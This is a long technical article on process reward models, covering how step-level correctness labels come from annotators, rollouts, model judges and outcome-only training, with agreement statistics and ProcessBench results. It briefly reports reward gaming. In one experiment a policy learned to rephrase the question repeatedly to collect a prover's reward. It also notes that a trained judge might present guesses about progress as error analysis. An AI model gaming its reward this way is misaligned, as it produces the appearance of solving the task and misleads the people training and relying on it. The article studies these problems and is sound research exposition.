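The policy correctly counted 5 × 6 = 30 outcomes for the two moves. It then wrote that Alice and Bob must exchange balls of the same colour, and that "There are five colors, so there are five ways" to do so, which gives 5/30, or 1/6. But if Alice moves a blue ball, for example, Bob then has two blue balls and can return either one. There are two ways for each of the five colours, or ten in total, so the answer is 10/30, or 1/3.

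The PRM marked the step as correct. A person might too, since each clause sounds right and the error is an omission. The paper's other examples include an algebra step that collected terms on one side of an equation without changing the other side. These errors are much harder to notice than "2 days in a day" in the face-mask solution.

### One objection or two

The trace-error figures in the table above are averages across the raters. Uesato and colleagues also report trace error when both raters must object to a solution and when one objection is enough. For the imitation policy with majority voting, it is 4.8% under the first rule and 18.0% under the second, so when at least one rater objected, the other did too only about a quarter of the time. For the solutions the PRM picked, the figures are 0.5% and 6.5%. In a sample of about 200, that is roughly one solution that both raters rejected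 and a dozen that only one of them did.

The PRM-picked solutions look better than the majority-vote ones under either rule. The absolute level of trace error is much less certain than this ranking.

The two raters gave the same verdict on 87% of these right-answer solutions. Most of the solutions were fine, so two people who each rejected about one in nine at random would agree 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34. On the training data, where the task was to find the first wrong step, agreement was 92% and kappa was 0.915. The researchers had used the same data to filter annotators, which inflates the agreement a little. But they attribute most of the difference in agreement to the solutions, because a wrong answer usually comes from a fairly obvious mistake, while a flaw in a solution that reaches the right answer tends to be subtle.

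Some of the annotators' objections were also trivial. Uesato and colleagues printed five randomly chosen trace errors, and on reflection they thought one of the solutions was correct. The annotator had rejected it because of a blank line before the final answer.

Step labels are most useful on solutions that reach the right answer, but annotators agree least on those solutions, which complicates the case for step labels. Such solutions are also scarce in both datasets. Uesato and colleagues picked problems that the policy usually got wrong, and only 14% of the solutions in PRM800K reach the correct answer.

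### Proofs, engineering and medicine

Later studies measured agreement on harder material. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) recruited 13 judges to grade 5,062 proofs by language models as correct or incorrect. The judges were all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection for it. *IMProofBench* (2025) covers research-level problems, and its graders recorded the kinds of error in each answer and how much progress it made. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) had three engineers label every step of 300 solutions. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked physicians to find wrong steps in medical reasoning into which language models had inserted errors.

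| Judgement | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues: is the proof correct? | 90.4% | – |
| *IMProofBench*: is the end result correct? | 93.7% | – |
| *IMProofBench*: does the answer contain incorrect logic? | 66.7% | – |
| *IMProofBench*: progress, from 0 to 3 | 56.2% | 0.40 |
| Gull and colleagues: is the final answer correct? | – | 0.97 |
| Gull and colleagues: is the step correct? | – | 0.78 |
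| Zheng, Wang and colleagues: is the step wrong? | 84.7% | 0.69 |

The tasks differ too much to rank the fields. But in both studies that asked about results and reasoning separately, experts agreed more on the results than on the reasoning.

Experts in the Open Proof Corpus disagreed mostly because they made mistakes, rather than because they had different standards. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and clarified the instructions wherever they were the cause, but most of the inconsistencies arose because one judge had overlooked errors in a proof, which clearer instructions can't fix. Much of the disagreement between the engineers in Gull and colleagues' study could likewise come from each engineer's own inconsistency. When an expert labelled the same steps twice, kappa between the two passes was 0.83, not much above the 0.78 between different experts. At research level, experts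 can also disagree because one of them lacks the relevant knowledge. Second graders on *IMProofBench* sometimes marked a solution wrong because they didn't know that a theorem it cited exists. The main graders should do better because they wrote the questions themselves.

Newer annotator instructions spell out the standards in much more detail. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected step labels on olympiad solutions by leading models. Its annotators had to check that each theorem's conditions held before accepting its use, and that claims like "case 2 is similar" were true. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test set of university-level proofs, uses a six-level scale instead of a yes-or-no label, with 0.25 for a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 for an oversight in the writing. Its graders had to give full credit to any complete proof, even if its approach differed from the reference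 proof's. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tells annotators to record every relevant issue up to the first fatal error, instead of stopping at the first minor defect.

Annotators increasingly see a model's assessment while they work. *AdvancedMathBench* shows its annotators model-written error analyses and guesses at the first wrong step, and tells them not to trust these by default. Dekoninck and colleagues gave their judges a list of possible problems from OpenAI's o4-mini model, without a verdict. The judges reported that the list made them faster and more accurate. To check for bias, the researchers compared how often judges agreed with o4-mini's own grades before and after the lists were introduced, and found no significant difference. A judge who relies on such a list could still miss problems it leaves out.

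### What a PRM learns from imperfect labels

A PRM learns to predict how annotators will label a step. Suppose 70% of annotators accept the n² formula without a proof and 30% reject it. Training uses the same logarithmic penalty as for comparisons. The average penalty is 0.69 if the PRM gives "correct" a probability of 0.5, 0.93 if it gives 0.95, and 0.61, the lowest possible, if it gives 0.7. So with enough data, the PRM scores the step 0.7.

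A reward model might give a step 0.7 because annotators were split over the standard for judging it. It might also give 0.7 to a long multiplication because it is uncertain whether the result is correct. A developer who sees only the score can't tell these cases apart, and multiplying the scores across a solution treats both as a 30% risk of error.

Missed errors do a different kind of damage. Suppose annotators overlook a share m of all wrong steps, purely at random. A step with probability v of being valid then gets a "correct" label with probability

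v + m(1 − v)

With m = 0.2, a step that is certainly wrong scores 0.2 instead of 0. Individual steps stay in the right order, since a higher v still means a higher score, but whole solutions may not. For example, one solution might have nine perfect steps and one certain error, while another has ten steps that each have an 80% chance of being valid. The product rule scores them 0 and 0.11 with perfect labels, but 0.20 and 0.17 with the missed errors, which ranks the solution with the certain error first.

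Real annotators are unlikely to miss errors at random. *IMProofBench* found that models tend to make a single wrong claim and state it confidently, for instance by calling it a well-known result. If annotators miss such claims more often than clumsy ones, the PRM will learn that confident claims are usually correct, and more labels from the same people will only reinforce this. This could explain why the PRM failed on the ball exchange, but it might equally have failed with perfect labels. Lightman and colleagues mention that their PRM slightly favoured positive labels. To compensate when using it to label steps for smaller models, they treated a step as wrong if the PRM assigned a negative label a probability above 20%.

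Agreement rates can't detect an error that everyone misses, because two annotators who both overlook it agree. Dekoninck and colleagues estimated each judge's error rate, p, by solving

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

which gives about 5%. The formula assumes that judges err independently. If some mistakes are hard for everybody to see, judges will often miss them together, and the true error rate is higher than 5%.

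One way around this is to plant errors and count how many the experts catch. Gull and colleagues hid four defective items among the problem templates that experts in each branch of engineering were certifying, and every expert rejected all four. But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so catching them all doesn't rule out shared blind spots.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues found direct evidence that better labels make a better PRM. They trained matched PRMs with and without the physicians' review of the training labels. The review raised the share of wrong steps that the PRM caught by 6.55 percentage points, and cut its false alarms on correct reasoning from 5.6% to 2.1%. However, the labels reflect language models' judgement as well as the physicians', because the researchers accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three models supported it. They dropped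 1,600 cases that failed this vote, and the physician may have been right in some of them.

Even with the review, the PRM missed nearly half of the errors where a solution skipped a necessary earlier step, and about a third of those where a solution omitted a safety check. Step labels are generally poorly suited to omissions. According to the instructions for *Hard2Verify*, when a proof omits a case, there is no concrete step to mark as wrong.

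### The cost of careful labels

Labeling difficult reasoning carefully takes a lot of time. *QEDBENCH* used 48 experts, who spent more than 1,000 hours on its proofs. *Hard2Verify* used 52 annotators for an initial round and three rounds of review. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review. Pandit and colleagues put the total at over 500 hours for 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step. At that rate, a dataset the size of PRM800K would take around 215,000 hours, which is more than a century of full-time work for one person.

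## Step labels inferred from final answers

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps without having an annotator read them. It relies on checking final answers, which a program can do with little computation. A language model continues the solution several times from the step in question, and a program counts how many continuations end in the right answer.

### Soft and hard labels

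Researchers call each continuation a rollout. Suppose a solution to the odd-numbers problem starts by pairing the numbers into five 20s. The solver, which is the model that writes the rollouts, receives the problem and this first step and writes eight endings. It chooses its words partly at random, so the endings differ. If six of them arrive at 100, the step can get either of two labels:

soft label = successful rollouts / all rollouts = 6/8 = 0.75

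hard label = 1 if at least one rollout succeeds, otherwise 0

The hard label here is 1. The developer labels every step of many solutions this way and trains a PRM to predict the labels. The trained PRM doesn't need rollouts or a known answer, so it can score solutions to new problems. *Math-Shepherd* used eight rollouts per step.

The argument for the hard label is that if sound reasoning leads from a prefix to the right answer, the prefix probably contains no fatal error, however rarely the solver finds that path. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, accept this argument but set aside false positives, which are wrong steps labeled correct. These occur because the solver can correct or ignore a wrong step instead of building on it. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data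 Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, give an example in which the sixth step contains an obvious error but the solver still reaches the right answer.

### How often the labels are wrong

Some methods label a step "correct" if at least one of eight rollouts from it reaches the right final answer, and "wrong" otherwise. If the solver succeeds 10% of the time from a valid step in a hard problem, that step is labeled "wrong" with probability 0.9^8, or 43%. If the solver recovers 30% of the time from a flawed step, that step is labeled "correct" with probability 1 − 0.7^8, or 94%.

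Changing the number of rollouts doesn't solve the problem:

| Rollouts | Valid step labelled wrong | Flawed step labelled correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 4 | 66% | 76% |
| 8 | 43% | 94% |
| 32 | 3% | over 99.9% |

With more rollouts, the valid step is more likely to be labeled correct, but so is the flawed one, because the solver has more chances to recover from it. Soft labels average 0.1 for the valid step and 0.3 for the flawed one, so the flawed step ranks higher, and extra rollouts only make that ranking more certain.

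*Math-Shepherd* checked 160 steps by hand and found the hard labels right 86% of the time with four rollouts and slightly less often with more, a drop it attributes to false positives. The labels are worse on harder material. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compares hard labels from seven solvers with the human labels in PRM800K and finds that they agree on only 61% to 67% of steps. Labels from a solver with 32 billion parameters matched the human labels slightly less often than those from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

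A rollout label estimates one particular solver's chance of reaching the correct final answer from a given step, so a PRM trained on such labels learns to predict that chance rather than whether the step is correct. It will still often find errors, because errors usually lower the chance. But if the solver is good at repairing a certain kind of mistake, the PRM will learn to give high scores to steps that contain it.

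### Finding the first error with fewer rollouts

Rollouts also take a lot of compute. Labelling a 16-step solution with eight rollouts per step takes 128 completions, most of them several steps long. Luo and colleagues reduce the compute with OmegaPRM, a method that looks only for the first error in a solution that ended in a wrong answer.

OmegaPRM uses binary search to find the error in a solution. For a 16-step solution, the solver first writes eight rollouts from the end of step 8. If any of them succeeds, the method assumes that the first eight steps are sound and searches steps 9 to 16. If all fail, it searches steps 1 to 8. Each round halves the range, so the method finds a single step after four rounds and 32 rollouts. In general, a solution of M steps takes about k × log₂M rollouts instead of k × M, where k is the number of rollouts per round.

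OmegaPRM also keeps its earlier rollouts in a tree, where solutions that begin the same way share a branch. It searches the failed rollouts for errors one at a time. It prioritizes those that failed from a prefix with a high success rate, because the solver should have been able to avoid the error.

Luo and colleagues collected over 1.5 million step labels this way. With the resulting PRM, Gemini Pro's accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4%. But the higher figure came from combining the PRM's scores with voting over many solutions. Voting usually helps even without a reward model, so only part of the gain is due to the labels.

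False positives do more damage in a binary search than in step-by-step labelling. Suppose the first error is in step 5 and the solver recovers from it 30% of the time. The rollouts from step 8 will include a success 94% of the time, assuming nothing else goes wrong in between. The method then moves on to the second half and labels step 5 "correct", along with the steps around it.

Sun and colleagues replace the "at least one success" rule with a ratio, the success rate after a step divided by the success rate from the bare problem. They call the step correct if the ratio is above 0.5. In computing success rates, they weight each rollout by the probability the solver assigned to its text instead of counting all rollouts equally. A flawed step with a 30% success rate fails if the solver gets the bare problem right 90% of the time, since 30/90 is 0.33. The valid step with a 10% success rate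 passes if the success rate from the bare problem is also 10%, since the ratio is then 1. A bad step still passes if it happens to raise the success rate. In the earlier table for the weak solver, "the average is 10, because there are ten numbers" raises it from 60% to 90%, a ratio of 1.5.

The search also adjusts to the problem's difficulty. In 22,000 wrong solutions, the first error tended to come early on hard problems and late on easy ones, so the search starts correspondingly early or late in the solution. The solver generates at least 16 rollouts from the problem alone and continues until more than ten have succeeded. Together, these changes reduce the computation needed for labelling by 64% compared with checking the steps in order.

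The resulting dataset has only 50,000 steps, but a PRM trained on it chose correctly 57.2% of the time when picking from 128 solutions by the small model Phi-3-mini. A PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels reached 56.2%, and one trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels reached 48.8%. When a different model wrote the solutions, PRM800K gave better results once training used more than 500,000 of its labels. These tests grade only the final answer, so they favour labels derived from final answers.

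### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

Setlur and colleagues want step scores to help a policy find answers, so for them, measuring value instead of validity isn't the defect it has been considered so far. A valid step doesn't help a policy that can't complete the argument from there.

Their objection to ordinary rollout labels is that a label reflects the whole prefix instead of the latest step. Suppose six of eight rollouts succeed before a step and three of eight succeed after it. The hard label is 1. The soft label is 0.375, which would be a good score on a difficult problem. But the step has halved the solver's success rate, and the progress score shows this:

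3/8 − 6/8 = −0.375

A progress score is noisier than a soft label because it depends on two estimates. If the solver succeeds 56% of the time both before and after a step, two batches of eight rollouts will still show a drop of three or more successes about 10% of the time. A developer who wants to reward small amounts of progress therefore needs many rollouts, or a PRM that averages out the noise over many similar steps.

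A policy can't simply use its own progress as an extra reward in reinforcement learning. The standard algorithm already compares how well things turn out after each step with how well they were going before it. Adding the policy's own progress gives it the same information twice, and Setlur and colleagues show that the direction of the update doesn't change. This is why they measure progress with a separate prover. They score each step as

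value for the policy + α × progress for the prover

where α sets how much the progress counts. Besides being neither too weak nor too strong to tell steps apart, a prover can't rank the steps in a way that is too much at odds with the policy's own ranking. A prover can meet both conditions and still be weaker than the policy it helps to train.

They tested this on Google's Gemma 2 models. The search has the policy propose several next steps at a time and keeps only the most promising partial solutions. Search with progress scores was over 8% more accurate than having an ORM choose among finished solutions with the same amount of computing. For the smallest policy, the best prover was the policy itself given four attempts, which did better than versions given two or 32. The largest policy, with 27 billion parameters, did better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with itself as the prover.

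In reinforcement learning, policies trained with progress scores were more than 7% more accurate than those trained with an ORM alone, and reached the ORM-trained policies' accuracy about six times faster. Earlier work with automatically labelled PRMs had gained only 1% to 2%. Setlur and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration. An outcome reward penalizes every step of a failed solution, while progress scores still reward the good steps. In one variant, they rewarded the strong prover's success rate itself instead of the change in it. The policy learned to rephrase the question repeatedly, because a strong prover can solve the problem from any rephrasing.

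These results are good evidence for using progress as a training signal. But finding where a solution went wrong requires labels that don't mark a wrong step as correct just because a continuation happened to reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* aims to produce such labels, on the premise that a step's correctness can't depend on which model continues from it.

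### Discounting rollouts that correct the step

The noise-aware method keeps the rollouts but adds a second model to check the successful ones. If a rollout reached the right answer by explicitly revising or rejecting the step, the method counts it as a failure. Suppose three of eight rollouts succeed after the step "the tenth odd number is 21", and all three contain something like "wait, it's 19". The success count falls from three to zero, and the hard label changes from "correct" to "wrong".

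This filter removes a false positive only when the solver explicitly corrects the mistake. A rollout that multiplies ten by ten after "the average is 10, because there are ten numbers" never corrects anything, so it still counts as evidence that the step is correct. The filter also doesn't fix the labels of valid steps from which the solver can't reach the right answer.

For those, the method relies on the PRM itself, which scores all the training steps again after a first round of training. Where its score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, and another round of training begins. For example, a valid step labeled 0 but scored 0.85 gets the new label 0.85. The threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 over three rounds.

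The researchers tested their PRMs on ProcessBench, where a PRM has to find the first error in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often the PRM finds the first error in flawed solutions and how often it passes sound ones, so it is low if either rate is low. On grade-school problems, a PRM trained on plain rollout labels passed 93% of sound solutions but found the first error in only 33% of flawed ones, for an F1 of 49. A PRM trained on so many false positives could be expected to be this lenient.

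Average F1 across the four parts of ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with plain rollout labels to 44.3 with the filter and 57.4 with the relabelling. One solution in the paper treats 481 as a prime number, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on plain rollout labels gave that step 89 out of 100, and the final PRM gave it 36.

The relabelling is less reliable than these results suggest. It assumes that when the PRM and a label strongly disagree, the label is usually wrong, because the filter has already removed most of the noise. But for the solver that produced the training data, the filter raised agreement with human labels only from 66.5% to 69.3%. With that much noise left, the PRM could also replace correct labels with wrong ones, though this evidently didn't happen often enough to hurt its ProcessBench score. The gains in choosing answers were smaller. When the PRM picked one of eight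 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.9%, but a simple majority vote got 75.8%.

### Measuring the shift towards the right answer

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, do without most of the rollouts. A language model can report how probable it finds any given text, so they ask how much a step changes the probability of the known answer. They then subtract the average change for several wrong answers:

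score = change in log p(right answer) − average change in log p(wrong answer)

Suppose pairing up the odd numbers raises the model's probability for the right answer, "100", from 20% to 40% and lowers its probability for the wrong answer "110" from 10% to 5%. The logarithm rises by 0.69 for the right answer and falls by 0.69 for the wrong one, so the score is 1.39. If the step had doubled both probabilities, the score would be zero. Lee and colleagues use four wrong answers per problem, mostly ones the model produced, and convert the scores to labels between 0 and 1.

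Subtracting the wrong-answer term is essential. A PRM trained on the score with both terms rated a random correct step above a random incorrect one 77% of the time. A PRM trained with only the right-answer term did so 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A step can make the right answer more probable just by mentioning numbers of the right kind, but it will often make wrong answers more probable too.

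Labelling took 84% less time than with eight rollouts per step and required 98% fewer generated tokens. The average ProcessBench F1 was 34.6, against 27.7 for soft rollout labels on the same solutions. Progress labels in the style of Setlur and colleagues did slightly better, at 36.6, but took about seven times as long to produce. They beat plain rollout labels even though this test is about finding errors, not solving problems, probably because a wrong step tends to lower the success rate even when plenty of rollouts still succeed, as in the drop from 6/8 to 3/8.

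The contrastive score is weakest at the start of a solution, where the model can't predict the answer well whatever the first step contains. Lee and colleagues found the early scores noisy, so they also tried using rollouts for the first step and contrastive scores for the rest. This raised F1 to 36.8 and still took 70% less time than using rollouts for every step. But the score still measures progress toward the answer, so a false step that leads the model to the right number should score well.

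### Learning which step to blame

Jia and colleagues train a PRM without rollouts. Their training data records only whether each solution ended in the right answer, and the PRM has to learn from this which step was responsible. They assume that a solution fails if and only if at least one of its steps is wrong.

The PRM gives each prefix a probability of containing an error, and a formula combines these into one probability for the whole solution, which training compares with the outcome. When the researchers tried the obvious formula, taking the highest of the probabilities, the PRM stopped judging the steps and became an ORM. The last prefix contains the entire solution, so the PRM could predict the outcome from that prefix alone and give every earlier prefix the same meaningless score.

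They use a weighted average instead, in which prefixes with a higher error probability count for more:

weight of a prefix ∝ e^(error probability / α)

If the PRM gives four successive prefixes error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.48 and the maximum is 0.9. The weighted average is 0.61 with α = 1 and 0.85 with α = 0.2. Every prefix keeps some weight, so the PRM's scores for the early ones still affect the average, but the prefixes with high error probabilities have most of the influence.

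The PRM can learn where the errors are because sound openings occur in successful solutions as well as failed ones. If it gave "pair them up" a low score to account for a failure, its training loss would increase on all the successful solutions that open the same way. A step like "the tenth odd number is 21" occurs mostly in failures, so giving it a low score adds little loss.

On the *Math-Shepherd* solutions, this method reached an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for the original rollout labels with the same base model and 30.8 for OmegaPRM's labels. The researchers chose α using one of the four parts of ProcessBench, which slightly favours their method.

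The assumption fails when a solution reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. The face-mask solution from the DeepMind study ends in the right number, so training treats "there are 2 days in a day" as sound. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues marked a solution as wrong if human annotators had found a bad step in it, whatever its final answer. These labels didn't identify the bad step, yet the PRM trained on them came close to one trained on all the individual step labels. So one label per solution may be enough to train a PRM to locate errors, provided the label records whether the reasoning was sound.

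### Step checking as a by-product

A model that writes out its reasoning before judging a solution often checks the steps one by one, even if it only has to decide whether the final answer is right. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TIPS, a method that strengthens this tendency. The model reads a solution, reasons about it, labels each step, and then predicts whether the solution is right. It gets a reward of 1 if this prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of how it labeled the steps.

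Training on 3,200 solutions raised the ProcessBench F1 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, from 60.3 to 85.2. The version without extended reasoning went from 63.8 to 77.7, whereas training it on cleaned-up rollout labels gave 61.7. The improvement depends on the model writing out its reasoning. When Fan and colleagues had the model output its labels directly, the same training raised F1 by only 0.7 points.

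They also offer a mathematical argument, which gives a lower bound on how much the model's reasoning must reveal about the step labels:

information about the steps ≥ initial uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty due to the model's error rate − uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if all the step labels were known

Suppose half of all solutions are right and the model can't tell which before it reasons, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If it then predicts the outcome with a 10% error rate, the second term is 0.47 bits. In mathematics the last term is close to zero, because the step labels nearly determine the outcome. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. But a model that knows there is an error, but not where, already has that much information. The bound therefore can't explain why TIPS helps models locate errors, so the support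 for the method comes from the experiments.

In one of those experiments, the method failed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly became better at predicting outcomes, but its F1 for finding errors peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suspect that it learned to reach a verdict without properly checking each step. A version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both tasks together, so the method seems to need a model that already tends to check solutions step by step.

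The gains were also smaller on agent tasks such as web research and customer service, where Qwen3-4B-Thinking found the first error in 49.1% of runs, up from 43.7%. An agent can fail because it didn't look something up. No single step is clearly wrong in that case, so predicting the failure teaches the model less about the steps.

### Problems without a known answer

All these methods need to know how solutions turned out, but they differ in what exactly has to be on file:

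| Method | Rollouts needed for labelling | What must be known |
|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd*, OmegaPRM | yes | an answer that a program can check |
| Progress scores | yes, from the prover | an answer that a program can check |
| Noise-aware training | yes | an answer that a program can check |
| Contrastive scores | none, or only for the first step | the right answer and some wrong ones |
| Weakest link (Jia and colleagues) | none | whether each solution is right |
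| TIPS (Fan and colleagues) | none | whether each solution is right |

Rollouts need an automatic check because grading eight new endings for every step by hand is impractical. This rules out most proofs, where the conclusion is given in advance and only the argument counts, as well as essays, legal advice and unsettled research questions. Contrastive scores need an answer short enough for its probability to be meaningful, which rules out much the same tasks.

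Step labels inferred from final answers can be uninformative even when the correct answer is known. On a four-option multiple-choice question, a solver that guesses is right 25% of the time, so at least one of eight rollouts succeeds with probability 90%, and almost any step gets the hard label "correct". On a very hard problem, every rollout fails from every prefix, so the labels contain no information. Lee and colleagues left extremely difficult problems out of their training data for a similar reason.

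Trained PRMs can score proofs and other work without a known answer, but there is little evidence here of how well they do so, because the results above come mostly from mathematics problems with short answers.

The last two methods in the table look more promising for proofs, because an expert could mark each solution. This would save the expert little work, though, because an expert who rejects a proof has usually already found its first mistake, which gives the step label.

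## Step labels from models and formal checkers

A language model can read a solution and mark its first bad step, as people did for Lightman and colleagues. Researchers call a model used this way a model judge. It needs no rollouts or reference answer, so it can label proofs as well as calculations.

### The judge's instructions

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the full prompt for its judge, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The prompt contains the problem and the whole solution being judged, split into numbered paragraphs, but no reference solution or correct answer. The judge must write an analysis of each paragraph in order, recalculating where necessary. If it finds an error, it must explain it, suggest a correction, skip the remaining paragraphs and conclude "Incorrect".

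The verdict gives a label for every paragraph up to the first error. Developers can train a smaller PRM on these labels or use the verdicts directly as scores. Zhang and colleagues used them as scores to choose among eight solutions per problem, picking the one with the largest share of approved steps. With the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview as the judge, 65.3% of the chosen solutions had the right answer, compared with 66.2% for a majority vote. The same judge reached 67.6% when it compared whole solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament.

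Judges differ in how much of the solution they see. The judge in *GPRM* (2026) also reads the later steps, and checks whether they make reasonable use of the current step and whether that step still helps solve the problem. During a search, the policy must therefore finish the solution before the judge can score a candidate step. *RelPRM* (2026), which covers reasoning about images, hides the later steps from its scorer. Later steps can show that an idea failed, but a plausible ending might also lead a judge to accept a bad step.

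The question a judge is asked affects its step labels as much as the evidence it is given. *PRO-Step* (2026) covers systems that look up documents before they answer. The reasoning model QwQ-32B labelled the systems' steps, and Claude Opus 4.7 then relabelled 500 of them under the same written rules. Cohen's kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches, and only 0.12, barely above chance, for reasoning steps, where the judge had to decide whether the text added "new useful information". The last figure rests on only about 50 steps, but it fits ReasonEval's trouble with redundancy.

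### Judges that write out their checking

Most PRMs output only a score for each step, so they have to detect an error such as "the tenth odd number is 21" in a single pass. A judge that can write may list the odd numbers before giving a verdict, which would show that the tenth is 19.

STEPWISER, Xiong and colleagues' judge, reads the problem, the steps so far and one new chunk, then writes an analysis that ends with "Positive" or "Negative". They trained it by sampling 16 rollouts from each point in a solution, labelling each chunk by how the success rate changed, and rewarding the judge whenever its verdict matched the label. The judge in *GPRM* also writes an analysis before it marks a step correct or incorrect.

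With the best labelling rule, the 7-billion-parameter STEPWISER reached an average F1 of 61.9 on ProcessBench, against 39.7 for a number-only PRM trained on the same labels. But the two also differed in how they learned, since the number-only PRM was trained on fixed examples and STEPWISER by reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues separated the two effects using a slightly different labelling rule:

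| Judge | F1, 1.5 billion parameters | F1, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Number only, fixed examples | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Verdict only, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Written checking, reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

Writing added 12.6 points for the larger model and only 1.9 for the smaller one, so it seems to help only if the model is good enough to do the checking. When 56.5% of the training labels were positive instead of 50%, the larger judge approved too many steps, and its F1 fell from 60.5 to 47.9.

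The judge is prompted to decide whether the chunk contains an explicit error, but its reward depends on whether rollouts do better or worse after the chunk. A judge could therefore learn to guess at progress and present the guess as an error analysis. The ProcessBench scores, which are based on human labels, suggest that this wasn't a serious problem here.

Xiong and colleagues also used the judge to filter the policy's output. Whenever the judge rejected a chunk, the policy discarded it and generated another, up to five times. Average accuracy on two mathematics test sets rose from 57.4% to 63.3%, compared with 61.5% using the best number-only PRM. The judge's lead in correct answers was therefore about two points, much smaller than its lead of more than 20 points in finding errors.

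### The Qwen team's comparison of label sources

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on labels from rollouts, their judge and people. They measured each version's F1 at locating the first error on ProcessBench. The table gives the average F1 over the benchmark's four parts and the scores on the easiest part (GSM8K) and the hardest (Omni-MATH).

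| Source of labels | Samples | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, same data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The human labels gave the best results with less than a third of the data, even though they cover only MATH problems and half of the test is harder than that. Rollout labels did best on grade-school problems and very poorly on olympiad ones. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels found only 12% of the errors and still rejected almost half of the sound solutions. This would be expected if the solver often failed to finish hard problems from valid steps. The PRM trained on the judge's labels was mostly too lenient, passing 95% of the sound solutions but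 finding only 22% of the errors.

Rollouts and the judge labelled the same solutions, so their labels can be compared directly. Human labels can't be compared as directly, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately picked wrong solutions that had fooled their PRM. Each label on such a solution may be more useful for training than a label on an ordinary one, which could explain some of the human labels' advantage.

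A PRM also learns only part of what its judge can do. When prompted directly, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 46.5 for the PRM trained on its labels and 56.5 for the PRM trained on human labels. The judge is about ten times the size of these PRMs and can write out its reasoning as it checks.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic sources. They kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge placed the first error at the same step, or agreed that there was none. About 40% of the data survived this consensus filtering. A PRM trained on what was left did about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all of the rollout labels. (Choosing among eight solutions hardly separated the three, because that test grades only final answers.)

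Keeping only the labels on which both sources agree reduces the error rate. Suppose each source gets a yes-or-no label wrong 20% of the time, independently of the other. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so they agree on 68% of the labels, and about 6% of those are wrong. The errors are plausibly independent to some extent, since rollouts mislabel a step when the solver recovers from a mistake or makes a new one, while a judge mislabels a step when it overlooks something. But the filter still keeps a wrong label when the judge misses a subtle error and the solver happens to recover from it. The filter probably also removes many of the hard cases, where the two sources are most likely to disagree.

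In a larger experiment, the filter cut 3 million samples to 1.5 million. Hard and soft labels performed about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. The judge presumably removed many of the flawed steps that hard labeling had wrongly labeled correct.

### Prompted and trained judges in 2026

The PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released scored 73.5 (7 billion parameters) and 78.3 (72 billion). OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 with a prompt and no special training for the task. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, scored 61.9.

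Prompted models still locate errors well. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) needed a judge to locate errors in thousands of solutions, and first tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 ProcessBench items from the two easier parts. The judge identified the exact step for 85 of 100 errors and passed 97 of 100 error-free solutions, for an F1 of about 91. o1-mini scored about the same on those two parts (93.2 and 88.9), although Claude Opus 5.5 is a far stronger model. The test may have little room left for improvement at this level. Nine of the 15 misplaced errors were only one step off, and people can disagree about exactly where a mistake begins.

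The judge then reviewed 3,873 solutions. In 32 of them, the final answer was wrong but the judge had marked no step as wrong. This check takes almost no work, but it doesn't detect errors that the judge assigned to the wrong step.

Trained judges have come much closer to prompted ones. The 4-billion-parameter model trained with TIPS scores 85.2, close to o1-mini's 87.9, and it also writes out its checking. On this test, writing out the checking seems to matter more than whether the judge was trained or only prompted.

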